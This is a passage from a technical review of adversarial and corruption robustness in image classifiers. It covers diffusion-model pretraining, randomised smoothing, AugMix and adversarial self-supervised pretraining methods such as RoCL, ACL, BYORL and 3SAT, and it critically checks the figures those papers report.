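Diffusion models are a more promising candidate, because removing noise from images is the task they are trained on. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, built classifiers from diffusion models trained without labels:

1. Choose a timestep t, which sets how much noise to add.
2. Mix the image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise z to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows.
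3. Run the frozen diffusion model on $x_t$ and take the features from one of its blocks.
4. Train a small classifier, or "head", on those features with clean images and labels. The head is either a linear layer or a single attention layer.

The noise can drown out a small perturbation, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. With the usual noise schedule for this kind of model, its standard deviation per pixel value is about 0.02 at t = 10, 0.05 at t = 30 and 0.15 at t = 90, while 8/255 is about 0.03. The results for an attention head on CIFAR-10 show the cost:

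| Timestep | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 2% |
| 30 | 85% | 25% |
| 90 | 73% | 39% |

Raising the timestep here increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, much as raising the weight β does in TRADES. Pretraining without labels therefore hasn't removed the trade-off.

In a second set of tests, three linear and three attention heads on frozen diffusion models had between 71% and 82% clean accuracy, compared with 97.88% for a normally trained vision transformer. The gap of 16 to 27 points overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the transformer was a ready-made model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, whereas the diffusion models were pretrained without labels. Under AutoAttack, the transformer's accuracy fell to 0%, the linear heads' to 4% or 5%, and the attention heads' to between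 46% and 56%.

The figures for the attention heads can't be right. AutoAttack includes APGD, its own version of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under APGD alone. But the best attention head has 56% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 44% under APGD. All six heads also score about as well under ten-step PGD as on clean images, or slightly better, so that attack seems not to have worked. The table doesn't give the perturbation budget.

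Randomness might explain some of this. The classifier adds new noise each time it processes an image, so a single gradient is a poor guide to what will fool it on the next run. A proper attack averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, but Yagoda and colleagues don't describe doing so. For this reason, RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers. The ImageNet results (61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under attack for a linear head) come from ten-step PGD, again with no stated budget, so they don't establish robustness either.

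Yagoda and colleagues present the method as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less compute, and acknowledge that it is less accurate and less robust. Even if the reported accuracies of 73% on clean images and 44% on attacked images are correct, they are far below the 93.7% and 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

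A diffusion model can also clean up an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined this idea in 2022 with randomised smoothing, a method that gives a mathematical guarantee. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, removes the noise from each copy with the diffusion model, classifies the results and takes a vote. If the classifier picks the winning class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$, the vote can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

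$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. A small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly compared with its width, so most copies still get the same label.

Carlini and colleagues used two existing networks, neither adversarially trained, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Unlike accuracy measured under a particular attack, this figure can't fall when someone invents a better one. But the budget is only a quarter of the smaller ℓ2 budget in common use for ImageNet. The certificate also doesn't cover the standard ℓ∞ attack, which can change every value in a 224-by-224-pixel image by 4/255, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1. On CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is the standard ℓ2 budget, the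 certified accuracy was a little under two thirds. The best adversarially trained networks reach about 85% under AutoAttack at that budget, although this is an upper bound on their true robust accuracy and the certificate is a lower bound. Certifying each image also takes thousands of passes through both networks.

Other defences use the denoiser without a certificate, so their robustness is measured with attacks. Lee and Kim argued in 2023 that the usual attacks suit adversarially trained networks and can fail against a long, random denoising process. With attacks adapted to that process, they measured much lower robust accuracy than originally reported.

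## Self-supervised pretraining and common image corruptions

Encoders pretrained without labels do little better than supervised ones under attack, but they might still be more robust to common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. In *Transferable Unsupervised Robust Representation Learning*, submitted to ICLR 2021, Huang, Yu and Anandkumar combined a pretext task (the task an encoder solves in self-supervised pretraining) with image augmentation in the style of AugMix. They reported gains in clean accuracy and in robustness to both corruptions and adversarial noise, which would mean that accuracy and robustness needn't conflict.

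They also used similarity regularisation during fine-tuning. This adds a penalty to the loss when representations that should be similar diverge.

The gains on clean and corrupted images may be largely unrelated to the absence of labels, because AugMix improves accuracy on both kinds of images in ordinary supervised training.

### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted training images that vary a lot but still look like the original. Applying many random operations in a row gives variety but can ruin the image, so they blend several short chains of operations instead:

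1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating or shifting the image, and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, and blend the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the outcome with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second altered version.

The network then trains on the loss

$$L(p, y) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{3}\Big(KL(p \,\|\, M) + KL(p_1 \,\|\, M) + KL(p_2 \,\|\, M)\Big),$$

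where $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and $M$ is their average. The part in brackets, divided by three, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree. Like the second term in TRADES, it rewards stable predictions and doesn't depend on the label. But TRADES looks for the worst perturbation within a budget, while AugMix draws two alterations at random.

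Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix the operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C test, including changes of contrast and brightness, noise, and blur. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AugMix lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% and mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. The second gain is smaller but still large when measured against the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported for the same architecture.

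On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues also compared AugMix with adversarial training. The table averages the results over four architectures. The last column is the chance that the prediction changes between neighbouring frames of a video in which an image gradually changes, for example by getting brighter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
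| Normal | 94.6% | 71.0% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 72.8% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 87.5% | 1.6% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.9 points and improved performance on corrupted images by only 1.8 points. AugMix improved performance on corrupted images by 16.5 points without lowering clean accuracy.

Most of this gain comes from the variety of the training images. For one of the four networks, random chains of operations alone lowered the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%.

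Improving corruption robustness can still reduce clean accuracy. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with training on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, mean corruption error fell further, to 64.9, but clean error rose to 25.2%, higher than with normal training.

All these networks learned from human labels. To show that self-supervised pretraining adds something beyond the effect of augmentation, a study would have to train a supervised encoder with the same augmentation and compare it with the self-supervised one.

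### Clean and corrupted pretraining images

Studies that compare encoders trained with and without labels seem to contradict each other. In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) took ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on clean ImageNet images and tested them on five other datasets. They changed the images' brightness curve or shuffled their patches or pixels, applying the same transformation to every image in a dataset. The classifier chose each label by a vote among the labels of the most similar training images. Two supervised encoders lost 40% and 41% of their accuracy on average, while nine self-supervised ones, including versions of SimCLR, BYOL and SwAV, lost between 33% and 37%.

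Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10. As fog or frost got heavier, SimCLR's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40%, while the accuracy of a supervised network with the same architecture and augmentations stayed fairly stable. But they had corrupted the training images, giving each one a corruption that stayed the same throughout training.

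Zhong and colleagues also ran a test with corrupted pretraining images, and its results agree with those of Van Assel and colleagues:

| Study | Pretraining images | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, ImageNet encoders on five datasets | Clean | loses 40–41% | loses 33–37% |
| Zhong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | loses 17% | loses 20–25% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes | Corrupted | loses 11% | loses 28% |
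| Van Assel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with fog or frost | Corrupted | fairly stable | loses up to about half |

(For the supervised network on 100 ImageNet classes, Zhong and colleagues state an average loss of 6.65%, but their eight individual results average 11.0%.)

So the studies mostly address different questions. Self-supervised encoders did better when they were trained on clean images and corruptions appeared only later, as happens when a user downloads an encoder pretrained on good photographs. They did worse when the training images were themselves corrupted, as they would be if a hospital pretrained on its own noisy scans.

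Van Assel and colleagues explain the second result with linear models. Their self-supervised encoder has to give similar outputs to two altered views of an image while keeping its outputs varied across images. It therefore keeps the components of the data with the highest ratio

$$\frac{v}{v + a},$$

where $v$ is how much a component varies between images and $a$ is how much the augmentations vary it. Suppose that a useful component has v = 4 and a = 1, which gives 0.8, and that a fixed corruption has v = 9 and a = 1, which gives 0.9. The encoder prefers the corruption, because it identifies each image more reliably than the useful component does. More images don't change these ratios. If the augmentations also add random noise of the same kind and strength as the corruption, its $a$ rises to 10 and its ratio falls to 0.47, so the encoder drops it. A supervised linear model doesn't need this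 help, because with enough labelled images it learns that the corruption doesn't predict the label.

Their experiments with deep networks fit this account. Adding fog to SimCLR's augmentations raised its accuracy on one foggy version of CIFAR-10 from 49.0% to 67.1%. But this requires knowing the corruption in advance, which the rules of ImageNet-C are meant to prevent.

Augmentations also explain part of what Zhong and colleagues found. Contrastive training compares random crops of an image, and crops of a shuffled image no longer share a layout. When they shuffled after cropping instead of before, MoCo v2's accuracy on one version of CIFAR-10 rose from 65.4% to 77.6%. Without shuffling, it was 82.6%.

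### Differences between training methods

The training recipe can affect robustness as much as the use of labels does. Zhong and colleagues tested two supervised vision transformers on strongly brightened CIFAR-10 images. One lost 24.2% of its accuracy. The other, DeiT, lost 4.9%, close to the losses of the self-supervised models DINO (4.0%) and MoCo v3 (4.4%).

Self-supervised methods also differ in how well they tolerate corrupted training images. Van Assel and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet images with three kinds of corruption. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, DINO lost 10.5% and BYOL lost 12.4%. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct the image's pixels, including corrupted ones, so when the noise is strong, more of what it learns is noise. Van Assel and colleagues prove for linear models that reconstruction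 is the safer choice when the noise is weak, because it then depends less on suitable augmentations.

An encoder that loses a smaller share of its accuracy on corrupted images isn't necessarily the better choice for them. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the masked autoencoder had the smallest relative loss (20.0%, against 20.9% for DINO). But its accuracy on clean images was only 77.1%, against 96.7% for DINO, so it averaged 61.6% on the corrupted images while DINO averaged 76.5%.

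Zhong and colleagues suspect that self-supervised encoders handle new corruptions better because they spread images of the same class more widely in feature space. To test this, they added a small term to supervised training that rewards evenly spread features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled patches rose from 39.7% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.2%. This suggests that the spread matters more than the absence of labels. Gupta and colleagues, however, blamed the same property for the vulnerability of contrastive encoders to attack. If both are right, a feature space that improves robustness to corruptions could also make an encoder easier to attack.

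### Adding noise to DINOv2 pretraining

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, tried to pretrain a more robust self-supervised model with less compute. They trained DINOv2 on images at half the usual resolution for the first three quarters of the epochs. For the last quarter, they used full-size images and covered a random square of each with Gaussian noise.

| Pretraining data | Measure | DINOv2 | FastDINOv2 |
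|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | Clean accuracy | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Accuracy on corrupted images | 46.8% | 52.9% |
| Full ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| Full ImageNet | Error on ImageNet-C | 56.5% | 56.7% |

On the smaller dataset, corruption robustness improved by 6 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But about 85% of that gain comes from four of the 19 corruptions, all kinds of noise, on which accuracy rose by 21 to 28 points. The average gain on the other 15 was 1.1 points. Without the noise squares, the low-resolution stage didn't improve average robustness. Since the model had trained on Gaussian noise, the result is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions than AugMix's.

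On full ImageNet, FastDINOv2 lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness to corruptions, but it needed less than half the computation.

### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

An encoder that handles corruptions well after pretraining may not do so after fine-tuning on a new task. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured this with eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, objects in unusual positions and ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned each model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for every variant.

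The models pretrained on the most data lost the most accuracy. A vision transformer pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, lost 38.1 points on average. The same architecture pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, lost 5.5 points, and one pretrained on ordinary ImageNet gained 1.3. Before this fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model was more accurate than the ordinary ImageNet model on all eight variants.

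Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs can cause this loss, as can fine-tuning on drawings and other unusual pictures. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 63.0% to 41.8%, while the standard ImageNet model's rose from 56.0% to 59.5%. The loss was greater with small fine-tuning sets.

This is weak evidence about self-supervised pretraining, because the models that collapsed were all versions of CLIP or close relatives, which learn to match images with their captions, and captions are a form of human supervision. The amount of pretraining data seems to matter more than the CLIP method, since a CLIP transformer of about the same size, but with larger image patches, lost 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million captioned images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion.

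The loss also depends heavily on how the fine-tuning is done. With a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1, although it and OpenAI's CLIP model were still the least robust models with that architecture. When only the final linear layer was trained, the loss was 2.0 points. A penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier training cut the loss to 12.5 points. Huang, Yu and Anandkumar's similarity regularisation is a similar remedy, so a gain from it may partly reflect robustness that ordinary fine-tuning removes.

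### Random changes and chosen ones

It is easier to improve clean accuracy and corruption robustness together than clean accuracy and robustness under attack, because random changes tend to cancel out. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the worst direction lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. If each feature instead moves by 0.06 up or down at random, accuracy falls only to 99.86%. Even Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature leaves it at 98.3%.

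A classifier can therefore keep its weak features and still be robust to noise, whereas robustness to the attack would require discarding them, which would leave it with 95% accuracy. Augmentation similarly doesn't penalise a pattern just because an attacker could reverse it. It gives the network more varied examples of each class, which can also improve clean accuracy.

On this distribution, high clean accuracy and adversarial robustness provably conflict, yet one classifier is highly accurate on both clean and noisy inputs. Gains on both ImageNet and ImageNet-C therefore can't refute a trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness. Only the gain that Huang, Yu and Anandkumar claim under adversarial noise bears on this trade-off, and it would be evidence against the trade-off only if it held up against a strong attack at a standard perturbation budget.

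## Self-supervised pretraining with adversarial examples

Encoders pretrained without labels on ordinary images have almost no robust accuracy at standard perturbation budgets. The obvious next step is to add adversarial examples to the pretraining. The usual attack increases the cross-entropy loss on the true label, but this pretraining uses no labels, so the attack needs a different loss.

### An attack that needs no label

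Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the contrastive loss. SimCLR already trains an encoder to match two views of the same image among many views of other images, so an attacker can try to make it mistake one image for another. Let z be the vector that the network produces for one view, P the set of vectors for other views of the same image, and N the set of vectors for views of different images. The loss is

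$$L(z; P, N) = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,n)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant. Suppose that τ = 0.5, and that z has a similarity of 0.9 to another view of its own image and 0.1 to a single different image. The fraction is then 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If a perturbation swaps the two similarities, the fraction falls to 0.17 and the loss rises to 1.78.

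Kim and colleagues call their method RoCL. One training step works like this:

1. Make two views of each image, a and b, by random cropping and recolouring.
2. Attack a with PGD, moving its pixel values in the direction that raises L(a; {b}, N). The result, a*, stays within 8/255 of a but looks to the encoder like a different image.
3. Compute L(a; {b, a*}, N) + λL(a*; {b}, N), where λ sets the weight of the attacked view.
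4. Update the network's weights to lower this total.

The update pulls all three views of an image together and pushes them away from other images. Without the push, the encoder could give every image the same output, which would be stable but useless for telling images apart.

After pretraining without labels, researchers use labeled images to turn the encoder into a classifier, either by training a linear probe or by fine-tuning the whole network. Either method can use clean or adversarial images, and this choice strongly affects the results.

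### Rotations, jigsaws and masked patches

The earliest work used simpler tasks than contrastive learning. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues trained a network adversarially with labels while also training it to predict how far an image had been rotated. The extra task improved robustness over adversarial training alone. But the gain depends on the settings. In later experiments on a ResNet-18 trained adversarially for small ℓ2 perturbations, giving the self-supervised loss more weight made the network less robust to larger perturbations.

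Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, moved self-supervision into a separate pretraining stage. The pretraining tasks were predicting rotations, working out the order of shuffled patches (Jigsaw), and choosing the right patch to fill a gap (Selfie). For each task, they perturbed the images to increase that task's loss. They then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially with labels. Both stages used the same CIFAR-10 training images.

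Pretraining on Selfie, the best single task, raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.83 points over adversarial training from scratch. An ensemble of three fine-tuned networks reached 86.04% clean accuracy and 54.64% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. Some of the ensemble's gain probably comes from combining networks, which helps with or without pretraining, so comparing it with a single network trained from scratch isn't fair.

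Chen and colleagues also tried every combination of normal and adversarial training for pretraining and fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning accounted for most of the robustness, while adversarial pretraining mainly made fine-tuning faster. Even normal self-supervised pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy by around 3 points over training from scratch. Much of the benefit therefore came from pretraining itself, not from the adversarial examples used in it.

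In the same year, Zhu, Zhang and Evans proposed a more general objective that doesn't depend on a particular puzzle. They trained the encoder to keep as much mutual information as possible between an image and its features under the worst perturbation. Mutual information measures how much the features reveal about the image. But features can reveal a lot about an image even when its class is hard to predict from them.

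### Contrastive pretraining under attack

RoCL pretraining gave an encoder considerable robustness without using labels. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a linear probe trained on clean images, Kim and colleagues measured 83.7% clean accuracy and 40.3% robust accuracy against PGD attacks at 8/255, compared with 91.3% and 0.6% for normal SimCLR. Ordinary adversarial training with labels had 81.6% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy, compared with 92.8% and 0% for normal training with labels. The loss in clean accuracy was therefore 7.5 points for RoCL and 11.2 points for adversarial training with labels.

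Training RoCL's probe on adversarial examples lowered its clean accuracy to 80.4% and raised its robust accuracy to 47.7%, a trade-off produced by changing only the last layer. In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss in the pretraining attack with a squared distance. Clean accuracy rose to 88.4%, while robust accuracy stayed at 40.1%. If those figures were right, the choice of attack during pretraining would matter a lot for clean accuracy.

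However, PGD was too weak a test. Fan, Liu and colleagues retested RoCL in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), using a probe trained on clean images. RoCL's robust accuracy was 39.5% under PGD but 28.4% under AutoAttack. The same change of attack lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained supervised network by only 2 percentage points.

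Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared three ways to pair the views. The encoder could match two attacked views, match an attacked view with a clean one, or match a clean pair and an attacked pair separately and add the two losses. The third worked best, and they called it ACL. Clean and attacked images go through separate batch normalisation layers, as in AdvProp, but ACL uses the layers for attacked images at test time.

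Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 with TRADES, using all the labels, and compared it with the same architecture trained from random weights. The robust accuracy figures are for PGD attacks.

| Dataset | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Selfie | 80.1% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 82.2% | 52.8% |
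| CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 49.1% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Selfie | 54.6% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 56.8% | 28.3% |

ACL improved clean and robust accuracy without new photographs or a larger network. Part of the loss in clean accuracy when TRADES starts from random weights is therefore due to the training method, although ACL also had 1,000 extra passes through the data. The gain is smaller for a larger network. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, ACL raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 85.1% and robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.7%.

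RoCL and ACL attack cropped and recoloured views of an image, while a real attacker perturbs the whole image. Fan and colleagues thought this mismatch was a mistake, so their method, AdvCL, adds an attacked version of the original image as a third view. In PGD tests with a linear probe, training with this view gave 80.2% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy, compared with 74.2% and 43.5% for a version that attacked the augmented views instead. Adding another view that contained only the image's fine detail improved the results slightly further.

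AdvCL also groups the training images into clusters, using the features of another pretrained encoder, and trains the new encoder to predict each image's cluster when the image is attacked. Without this step, clean accuracy was 77.7% and robust accuracy 48.9%. Clusters from a SimCLR encoder pretrained only on CIFAR-10 raised these to 80.3% and 50.1%. The full method uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and several sets of clusters, and reached 80.9% and 50.5%, so the outside images account for little of the improvement.

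### More images and fewer labels

*Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares adversarial self-supervised pretraining with adversarial training on pseudo-labelled data, using the same architectures and images for both. The comparison helps separate the effect of learned features from the effect of extra images.

Their pretraining method, BYORL, adapts BYOL. The attacker perturbs one view of an image so that the network's prediction differs from the output of a slowly updated copy of the network on another, clean view. The network then learns to match that output. In the larger experiments, BYORL trained on CIFAR-10 and on the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected with a classifier, so human labels still had an indirect influence.

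With few labels, BYORL was up to twice as accurate under attack as pseudo-labelling, probably because a classifier trained on only 500 images gives many wrong pseudo-labels, while pretraining doesn't need any. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, BYORL reached 75.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, compared with 72.9% for the best earlier network trained with all the labels. Given all the labels, BYORL was still more robust than pseudo-labelling against ℓ2 attacks, but a few points less robust against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

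Extra images were very important for BYORL too. With the widest ResNet-34, the 500,000 images raised clean accuracy from 81.3% to 85.0% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 52.8%. Without them, widening the network from two to four times the normal width hardly changed robust accuracy.

| Pretraining | Attack used in the test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal BYOL | ℓ2, 128/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
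| BYORL for ℓ2 attacks | ℓ2, 128/255 | 93.2% | 77.1% |
| BYORL for ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.6% | 50.9% |

All three rows use a linear probe trained on clean images, and the tests use a mixture of strong attacks, including Square Attack. BYORL's clean accuracy is 1.6 points below normal BYOL's for the ℓ2 budget, but 8.2 points below for the ℓ∞ budget.

On ImageNet, BYORL reached 65.1% clean accuracy and 45.4% robust accuracy at 4/255 with all the labels and an adversarially trained probe. With only 1% of the labels, it reached 47.1% and 31.6%, which is respectable for so few labels but far below the current ImageNet record.

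Gowal and colleagues also showed that this kind of training can easily fail if the attack is too weak. Pretraining against five steps of PGD gave 85.3% clean accuracy but only 1.1% robust accuracy, because the network learned to mask its gradients from the attack. Pretraining against 40 steps gave 79.6% clean and 43.4% robust accuracy. They found that learning robust features without labels requires stronger attacks during training than ordinary adversarial training does.

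### Why training without labels lagged behind

The contrastive loss doesn't quite match the final task. It pushes apart two different photographs of cats, so the encoder has to withstand perturbations that make one cat look like the other, even though a classifier could ignore them. Fan and colleagues argue that robust features learned this way may also separate the classes poorly, so they added clusters as rough substitutes for classes.

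Augmentation creates another conflict. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation because the encoder learns little from matching two views that are nearly alike. But heavily altered images differ from those the classifier sees at test time, and the attack makes the views even harder to match. DynACL, which Luo, Wang and Wang proposed in 2023, therefore starts with strong augmentation and gradually weakens it during training. With a linear probe, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.0%, compared with about 38% to 39% for ACL.

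DeACL avoids learning useful features and learning robust ones at the same time. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, describe its two stages. A normal self-supervised method first trains an encoder $f_1$ on clean images. A new encoder $f_2$ then learns to maximise

$$\mathrm{sim}\left(f_2(x), f_1(x)\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}\left(f_2(x^{adv}), f_2(x)\right),$$

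where the attacker chooses $x^{adv}$ to make $f_2(x^{adv})$ as different as possible from $f_1(x)$. This closely resembles TRADES. The normal encoder's features take the place of the label, and the other term keeps the output stable. The adversarial stage needs about 100 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the earlier contrastive methods, and works with features from any self-supervised method.

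Zhang and colleagues used DeACL's framework to look for the remaining losses. With a ResNet-34 and SimCLR on CIFAR-10, they measured these accuracies after fine-tuning:

| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 89.1% | 75.6% |
| Test | 83.3% | 56.6% |

They emphasise the 19-point fall in robust accuracy between training and test images, which they attribute to too little variety in the data and too little regularisation. But clean accuracy is already 11 points below 100% on the training images, and falls by only another 6 points on the test images. The supervised networks of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had 99.8% clean accuracy on their training images. So poor generalisation can explain only part of this method's loss of clean accuracy.

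Zhang and colleagues put strong augmentation back into the adversarial stage. Each combination of weak or strong augmentation with clean or attacked images gets its own batch normalisation layers, so the four kinds of input don't affect each other's statistics. Late in training, the researchers also perturb the network's weights in the direction that most harms the match between the two encoders. The network therefore has to withstand small changes to both its weights and the images, the "double perturbation" of the title.

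With a ResNet-34, this raised clean accuracy by more than 2 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 1 point on CIFAR-10, and both by more than 2 points on CIFAR-100. Strong augmentation therefore does not always harm robustness, and seems to do so mainly when the network has to process all the images in the same way.

### More crops per image

Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether it would help to show the encoder more crops of each image than the two SimCLR uses. Their method, based on the earlier EMP-SSL, uses 16 crops of varying size, attacks each one separately, and pulls the vectors of all the crops towards their average. A second term in the loss keeps the outputs varied, so that the encoder can't give every image the same vector.

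With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained linear probe, the 16-crop encoder reached 76.6% clean accuracy and 28.5% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 72.9% and 16.8% for SimCLR. It also trained in 530 minutes, compared with 934 for SimCLR, because it needed 30 passes through the data instead of 500. *An Empirical Study of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off and Training Efficiency* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2025), the journal version, also concludes that the method balances clean and robust accuracy better than SimCLR.

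A faster version reuses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the network's weights. Training took 97 minutes and gave 75.8% clean accuracy and 33.3% robust accuracy under PGD, or 27.7% under AutoAttack. Repeating this update more often on each batch mostly lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness to larger perturbations. But tripling the number of passes raised both clean accuracy, from 71.9% to 76.3%, and robust accuracy under PGD, from 34.9% to 37.5%. Insufficient training therefore explains some of the apparent trade-off between these networks.

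With a probe on whole images, the robust 16-crop encoder had 76.6% clean accuracy, about 10 points less than normal SimCLR's 86.7%. A normally pretrained EMP-SSL encoder had only 75.0% on the same test, but this doesn't show that the robust encoder lost no clean accuracy. The normal EMP-SSL encoder had trained only on small patches of fixed size, so whole images were unlike its training data. When the classifier averaged the features of 64 patches, the same encoder had 93.3%.

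Ghofrani and Jamshidi also report that their method beats adversarial training with labels, but their supervised networks were unusually weak. The best had 23.8% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with the 44.5% that Kim and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture. Some of Ghofrani and Jamshidi's AutoAttack figures are wrong. For the slower 16-crop encoder, they list 23.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 26.6% at 8/255, although a larger budget can only help the attacker. Their method probably does beat SimCLR, but the margin is uncertain.

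### 3SAT

In *3SAT*, Fang, He and colleagues (2025) report a ResNet-18 with 93.55% clean accuracy and 66.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. If these figures are correct, the model is 8.96 points more accurate and 11.25 points more robust than the best supervised ResNet-18 they found on RobustBench, which has 84.59% clean and 55.54% robust accuracy.

The method is simple. One part is ordinary BYOL on strongly augmented views. The other part attacks the original, unaugmented image x and pulls the features of x + δ towards those of x:

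$$L_{BYOL} + s(t)\, d\left(x, x+\delta\right), \qquad s(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{t-W}{K-W}\right).$$

Here d is the distance between the features, t is the current pass through the data, K is the total number of passes (1,000) and W is the length of a warm-up without adversarial training. The weight s(t) grows steadily after the warm-up. Without this weight, training collapsed, because an image and its attacked version start out so similar that the encoder can satisfy the adversarial term without learning anything useful. On CIFAR-10, W is zero, so s(t) rises from the start. On CIFAR-100, a warm-up of 200 passes raised clean accuracy from 51.1% to 57.9% and robust accuracy from 25.0% to 28.0%.

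3SAT doesn't use labels in pretraining, but it needs them for its best result:

| Use of labels after pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on clean images | 89.14% | 49.73% |
| Linear probe on adversarial examples | 88.23% | 54.81% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network | 93.55% | 66.79% |
| The same with 10% of the labels | 90.11% | 60.64% |
| The same with 1% of the labels | 83.33% | 52.25% |

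The network with the 11.25-point lead went through 25 passes of adversarial training with labels after its self-supervised pretraining, so the lead doesn't show that training without labels beats training with them. With the encoder frozen, 3SAT is slightly less robust than the supervised network it is compared with, but 3.6 to 4.6 points more accurate on clean images.

The fully fine-tuned result would still be remarkable. 3SAT would match the clean accuracy that RobustBench lists for the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, and come within 4 points of its robust accuracy. It would do so with a much smaller network and only the 50,000 original images, while the WideResNet-70-16 was trained on 50 million generated images. Even the supervised ResNet-18 that Fang and colleagues compare against was trained with the help of a generative model.

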